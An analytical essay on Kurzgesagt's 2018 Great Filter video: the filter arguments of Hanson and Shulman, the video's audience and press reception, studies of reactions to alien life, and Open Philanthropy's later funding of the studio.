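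With those numbers, about 100 civilizations in the visible universe would ever reach our stage, and 99 of them would have to fail, though not all in the same way. Some could die in nuclear wars and others from pathogens or ruined ecosystems. Hanson also counts a permanent ban on colonization as a failure. Dangers far too weak to be the whole filter could therefore make up the part still ahead of us.

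Hanson considers a much worse case, which he calls possible though unlikely, in which only one world in a million at our stage avoids nuclear war or ecological disaster. Our prospects would then be close to hopeless, but this would account for only six of the 22 zeros, so most of the filter would still be behind us.

### What to do about it

At the end of the video, the narrator says "Let's hope that that's not the case" about the idea that civilizations always ruin their planets, and then hopes that Mars is sterile. But finding out whether Mars has life will not change how dangerous our technology is.

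Hanson concludes that we should take more care. For example, he says we might protect ecosystems even if this substantially slowed economic growth, be especially cautious about physics experiments that could destroy the world, and give higher priority to projects that might help some people survive a disaster, such as Biosphere 2, a sealed artificial habitat in Arizona.

Some precautions could create a different filter. In *Two Types of Future Filters*, Hanson notes that a world government might prevent wars and other disasters caused by too little coordination. But it might also forbid anyone to leave for as long as life lasted, for fear that interstellar colonists would escape its control and outgrow it. Hanson considers both kinds of failure unlikely, worries about them about equally, and does not know whether more or less world government would be safer.

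The researcher Carl Shulman raised a deeper problem in *Future Filter Fatalism* (2012). He starts from a philosophers' story in which a man meets Death in Damascus and flees to Aleppo, where Death had planned to find him. If almost every civilization like ours fails, almost none has found a strategy that works, and whatever we decide to try, others have probably tried it and died. That includes being careful because of the Great Filter, since many of them must also have noticed that they saw no sign of other civilizations.

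This argument is stronger for common strategies than for rare ones. Suppose 99% of civilizations fail. If half of all civilizations try a strategy, it can work for at most 2% of them, because only 1% of all civilizations succeed. If only one in a thousand tries it, it could work every time. Shulman accepts that an unusual strategy might succeed, particularly if a bizarre fluke made it possible. He also accepts that a common strategy might improve our chances while leaving us almost certain to fail.

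Garrett wants strict global regulation of AI and faster progress toward living on several planets. But if AI has destroyed nearly every civilization, many of them probably tried to regulate it, which weakens the case for regulation. Garrett himself says that effective regulation may be impossible.

Shulman's argument applies only if a large part of the filter is ahead of us. If nearly all of it is behind us, there are few or no failed civilizations for us to resemble, and sensible precautions are as likely to work as they seem. Since we don't know which is true, the argument should lower our confidence in safety measures, but it is not a reason to give up on them. The video's viewers would feel safest if the filter is behind us, but that is also when safety measures could do the most good.

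## How many people the video reached and what it changed

The video has almost certainly had millions of views, but there is very little evidence about what its viewers came to believe. Nobody appears to have surveyed them, so the available evidence is press coverage, comments, and research on other videos and audiences.

### Views and press coverage

YouTube shows only a running total of views, and the first articles about the video came out on the day of its release, too early for a meaningful count. Kurzgesagt's other videos give a rough idea of the scale. Upcarta's page on one of them, *Why Does Fentanyl Feel So Good?*, lists older videos with 8 million to 27 million views each. The English channel has just over 4 billion views across more than 350 videos, an average of about 11 million. A few hits raise that average, including a 2020 video about the coronavirus with over 89 million views,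 but a total of around ten million would still be ordinary for this channel.

The view count differs from the number of people who watched the video, since some viewers watch twice and others leave after a few seconds. The count for the English upload also excludes any translated versions and copies posted elsewhere, such as one on Dailymotion from an account called In a Nutshell Animations. Kurzgesagt now has channels in eight other languages. Its page for potential sponsors, *Let's create together!*, gives an audience of more than 25 million people in nine languages, but that figure covers everything the studio makes today.

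Several websites promoted the video. On the day of its release, the astronomy writer Fraser Cain (2018) called it "the best video they've ever done" in his Universe Today article *Why Finding Alien Life Would Be Bad. The Great Filter*. Cain described Kurzgesagt as "our friends" and encouraged readers to donate to the studio, so his article was more a recommendation than a review. ScienceAlert republished it. The Indian site ED Times based an article on the video, and Boing Boing also shared it.

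These articles also give some idea of what people took from the video. Cain defined the Great Filter as an event that stops every intelligent civilization: "Something wipes them out every time." This leaves out the possibility that the filter is behind us, a misreading that the video's definition makes easy. He also wrote that evidence of alien life would make the Great Filter more likely, confusing the filter's existence with its position.

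ED Times' *Why The Discovery Of Alien Life Will Mean The Collapse* claims in its full headline that the discovery of alien life "will mean" the collapse of human civilization, whereas Kurzgesagt's narrator says only that it could mean our end.

The video may also have reached at least one student. In *Fermi Paradoxon and the great filter*, a post on a blog site of the Free University of Berlin, a student describes coming across a YouTube video on the Fermi paradox. The student sets out the same two scenarios as Kurzgesagt, with the filter behind us or ahead of us, and calls the second "very bad news". But the student may well have watched a different video, since the post doesn't include the video's title or the channel's name, and its figure of 10,000 habitable planets in the Milky Way is far below Kurzgesagt's 10 billion.

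### What viewers objected to

The discussion on Boing Boing's forum is the most detailed record of viewers' reactions from the time. Of the first 18 comments, about two-thirds argue that interstellar travel is too slow, too expensive or not worth the trouble. One commenter suggests that galactic colonization appeals only to people from an era when colonizing their own planet is still in fashion. Another calculates that the nearest stars are decades away even at a tenth of the speed of light, and argues that anyone able to build a ship that fast could build comfortable space habitats at home for far less. A third compares humans to rhesus macaques, which spread widely, and points out that chimpanzees and gorillas have mostly stayed where they were.

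Further down, a self-described fan of the channel complains that Kurzgesagt presents the Great Filter as the only possible solution to the Fermi paradox, as if it were an established fact. Others in the thread suggest that aliens may be hiding from us, that they may have a rule against contact, or that we may be among the first. One would have preferred the video to say that there "might be" 10 billion Earth-like planets rather than that there "are". Another finds it odd that a video with so much guesswork ends by advertising a site that teaches people to think like scientists.

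Some commenters defended the argument. One replied, much as Bostrom does, that distance alone cannot be the filter, because even a slow-moving species would have had time to fill the galaxy many times over.

Hardly anyone in the forum thread discussed the video's main claim, that bacteria on Mars would be bad news. Most critics rejected an earlier step, that civilizations would spread if they survived, and without that step an empty galaxy is no reason to worry. A few wrote about self-destruction, including one who called the video "a bit depressing" and guessed that the filter is the difficulty of building a sustainable society. The thread is useful for seeing where the argument fails to persuade, but people who comment on a forum are a small and argumentative minority, so it is a poor guide to how many viewers were persuaded.

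### How people react to news of alien microbes

To alarm people about a discovery of life on Mars, the video would have to overcome a strong tendency to welcome one. *How Will We React to the Discovery of Extraterrestrial Life?* (Kwon, Bercovici and colleagues, 2018), published three weeks before the video, reports three studies of how people respond to such discoveries. The studies used software that measures the share of words in a text that express positive or negative feelings.

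The researchers began with 15 news articles about possible signs of alien life or habitable planets, and found more than twice as many positive words as negative ones. Next they recruited about 500 Americans online and asked them to imagine that scientists had discovered microbes beyond Earth, then describe how they and humanity would react. In the last study, they randomly assigned about 500 other Americans to read one of two real *New York Times* articles. One reported the 1996 claim that a meteorite from Mars contained fossilized microbes. The other was about a synthetic cell that scientists created in 2010.

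| What people wrote about | Positive words | Negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Their own reaction to an imagined discovery | 5.1% | 1.3% |
| Humanity's reaction to an imagined discovery | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| The article on the Martian meteorite | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| The article on the synthetic cell | 5.1% | 2.0% |

People expected to take the news much better than others would. Readers of the meteorite article, who were reacting to a real claim, used nine times as many positive words as negative ones.

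One result seems to go the other way. Participants in the second study also rated their agreement with two statements, that they would be concerned about potential risks and that they would be excited about potential rewards. The average ratings were 4.0 for concern and 2.5 for excitement, and Kwon and colleagues report that people saw more risk than reward. But they describe the scale as running from 1 for "strongly agree" to 7 for "strongly disagree", which would mean that people agreed more with the statement about excitement. Either the description of the scale or the interpretation must be wrong.

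The aftermath of the 1996 meteorite announcement fits the positive pattern. *Communicating astrobiology and the search for life elsewhere* (2025) connects the founding of NASA's astrobiology institute in 1998 with the peak of public interest that the meteorite caused. It also warns that public interest in astrobiology is poorly understood and far from universal in the United States.

The people in these studies had not been given the Great Filter argument. Nobody repeated the studies with people who had seen the video, and word counts would be a crude way to detect a change in beliefs about extinction. A randomized experiment would work well. Researchers could randomly assign half of a group to watch the video and the other half to watch an unrelated Kurzgesagt video, then ask everyone how likely they think human extinction is, immediately and again some months later.

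### Clicks from a later video

The closest thing to a measurement of viewers' behavior comes from a different Kurzgesagt video, *The Last Human*, released on 28 June 2022. It is about how many people could live in the future if humanity survives, and it linked to an article on longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. The article was on the website of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and encourages people to work on existential risks, among other problems.

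Six days later, a commenter named Bella posted the results in a forum thread, *Kurzgesagt – The Last Human* (2022). The video had 4.2 million views, 3,134 people had clicked through to the article, and 85 of them had subscribed to the 80,000 Hours newsletter. That is about one click for every 1,300 views and one subscriber for every 49,000. Bella gives the subscription rate among these visitors as 2.24%, but 85 out of 3,134 is 2.7%. Both rates are below the site's usual 4.2%.

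The video has since reached about 12.4 million views. If people had kept clicking and subscribing at the same rate, it would have produced roughly 9,000 visits and 250 subscribers. Those subscribers would be a tiny part of the audience, but 250 people interested in the long-run future could be valuable to a small nonprofit, particularly if one or two of them changed careers.

Clicks probably miss much of a video's influence, because most people who enjoy a video never follow its links, and some look up the subject months later. Clicks also count people who were already interested. We can learn little from these numbers about the Great Filter video, which ended by sending viewers to Brilliant. A click on that advertisement would suggest an interest in science lessons rather than extinction.

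### Surveys of people who got involved

Another approach is to ask people who already care about these problems how they came across them. The best data come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Reducing existential risk is one of its main causes, along with global poverty and animal welfare.

In the 2024 Effective Altruism Survey, 2% of men and 0.4% of women said they had first heard of the movement through a video other than a TED talk. The figure was 5.6% among people who were non-binary or described their gender in another way, but that group was small. Far more respondents named a personal contact (17.9%) or 80,000 Hours (15.8%).

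Younger people may rely on videos more. In 2023, an organization that runs programs for altruistic teenagers in the UK analyzed answers from 63 participants, aged 15 to 18, who had already heard of effective altruism. Eight (13%) mentioned YouTube or a TED talk, and three (5%) had found out about it mainly that way. With so few people, the 13% could easily have been 7% or 23% by chance.

Neither survey identifies Kurzgesagt or measures concern about extinction. They would also miss the 2018 video's most likely effect, which is to make viewers worry about extinction. Its narrator never mentions effective altruism, so a viewer who began to worry in 2018 and found the movement through a friend two years later would correctly name the friend as their introduction to it. The low percentages are good evidence that videos rarely introduce people to effective altruism, but much weaker evidence about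 whether videos prepare people to be interested in it.

### Viewers who credit the channel

Some fans say that Kurzgesagt changed their lives. *We Lied to You... and We'll Do It Again*, a 2025 study by Young, Driessen and Pridmore in the journal *Kairos*, examined the 50 most-liked comments under a 2021 video in which Kurzgesagt explains how it simplifies science. Of these, 42 expressed appreciation and 29 showed an emotional or personal response. Several commenters wrote that the channel had inspired them to study science or influenced their choice of career.

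Young and colleagues call this the "long tail" of science communication, meaning effects that last long after someone first watches a video and that view counts don't measure. They argue that these effects matter more than audience size. The comments make it credible that years of watching a channel can change what some people do.

The comments don't show how common such changes are. Those with the most likes are the ones other fans enjoyed, and a video in which a popular channel talks about itself naturally attracts thanks. Two of the three researchers had also worked with Kurzgesagt on the project that produced the video. The changes people described were toward science in general, and someone who took up physics because of Kurzgesagt may never have thought much about extinction.

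### Later videos on existential risk

Kurzgesagt kept returning to the subject. In October 2019 it released a video with the Red Cross about what would happen if a nuclear weapon hit a city. According to the description on Episode Ratings, its makers had been "a bit oblivious" to the real effects until they did the research. *The Last Human* followed in 2022. The blog post *Is an alien invasion of Earth imminent asks Kurzgesagt* summarizes another video, in which Kurzgesagt returned to aliens and introduced the hard steps that the 2018 video had left out.

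AI had one sentence in 2018 and took longer to get much attention. *The Last Human* covered asteroids, climate change, nuclear weapons and disease, and a commenter in the forum thread about it complained that AI was missing. Another wondered whether Kurzgesagt had left it out to keep the mood optimistic. Kurzgesagt released *A.I. ‐ Humanity's Final Invention?* in August 2024. It is almost 17 minutes long, about twice the length of the Great Filter video. In VoiceTube's transcript of the opening narration, artificial superintelligence is "the most powerful tool, weapon, or maybe even entity". In the video's description, Kurzgesagt also invites anyone scared of an AI takeover to buy a "Survival Kit for the Future" from its shop.

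By then, viewers could hear about the risks of AI from many other sources. 80,000 Hours now has its own video channel, and its film *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence* has passed 10 million views. This makes it even harder to trace anyone's concern back to Kurzgesagt's 2018 video.

### Open Philanthropy's contracts

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funded some of the later videos. It is a grantmaker that wanted more people to think about these risks, and its money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It recommended three contracts with Kurzgesagt, worth about €6.7 million in total.

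Open Philanthropy's first contract with Kurzgesagt, in December 2021, was for €2,413,800 over two years. *Kurzgesagt — Video Creation and Translation* lists its purpose as making videos on effective altruism and humanity's long-run future, and translating existing videos. *Kurzgesagt — Short-form Video Content* describes a second contract, from March 2022, for €2,658,344 to make short videos for platforms such as TikTok. Only some of these videos were to cover the same topics. The third contract, in May 2023, was for €1,600,000. Open Philanthropy classed it as part of its work on building a community of people who want to reduce global catastrophic risks.

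Open Philanthropy's first contract with Kurzgesagt came almost four years after the Great Filter video, so its money cannot explain why the studio made the video. Kurzgesagt was already interested in extinction, which may be one reason Open Philanthropy chose it. The contracts are evidence that a grantmaker focused on these risks expected Kurzgesagt's videos to help, but they don't show how much the videos helped.

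In December 2022, another YouTuber criticized this funding in a video that accused Kurzgesagt of spreading propaganda for billionaires. The YouTuber estimated that the studio had received $7 million from the billionaires' foundations, twice as much as it had received from supporters on the donation site Patreon.

Kurzgesagt replied in a statement in January 2023, and then in a video, *How We Make Money on YouTube with 20M Subs*, which TheTVDB dates to 28 March 2023. According to Video Highlight's summary of the video, the shop brought in 40% of the studio's income over the previous eight years, YouTube advertising 13%, Patreon 9%, Open Philanthropy 5% and Gates organizations 3%. By these figures, the two funders together gave slightly less than Patreon supporters, which contradicts the critic's estimate. But the eight-year average understates Open Philanthropy's importance at the time, because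 its first contract was only 15 months old.

Kurzgesagt also said that its contracts let sponsors suggest a topic area but bar them from influencing a video's details or conclusions. One complaint from within effective altruism suggests that the studio kept some independence. After Kurzgesagt released a video about bringing life to another planet, a critic on the movement's forum objected that it ignored the suffering of wild animals, and reminded readers that Open Philanthropy was funding the studio.

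A funder can still have influence by choosing the topic. Paying for videos about the long-run future can change how often millions of people hear about extinction, even if the funder never edits a script.
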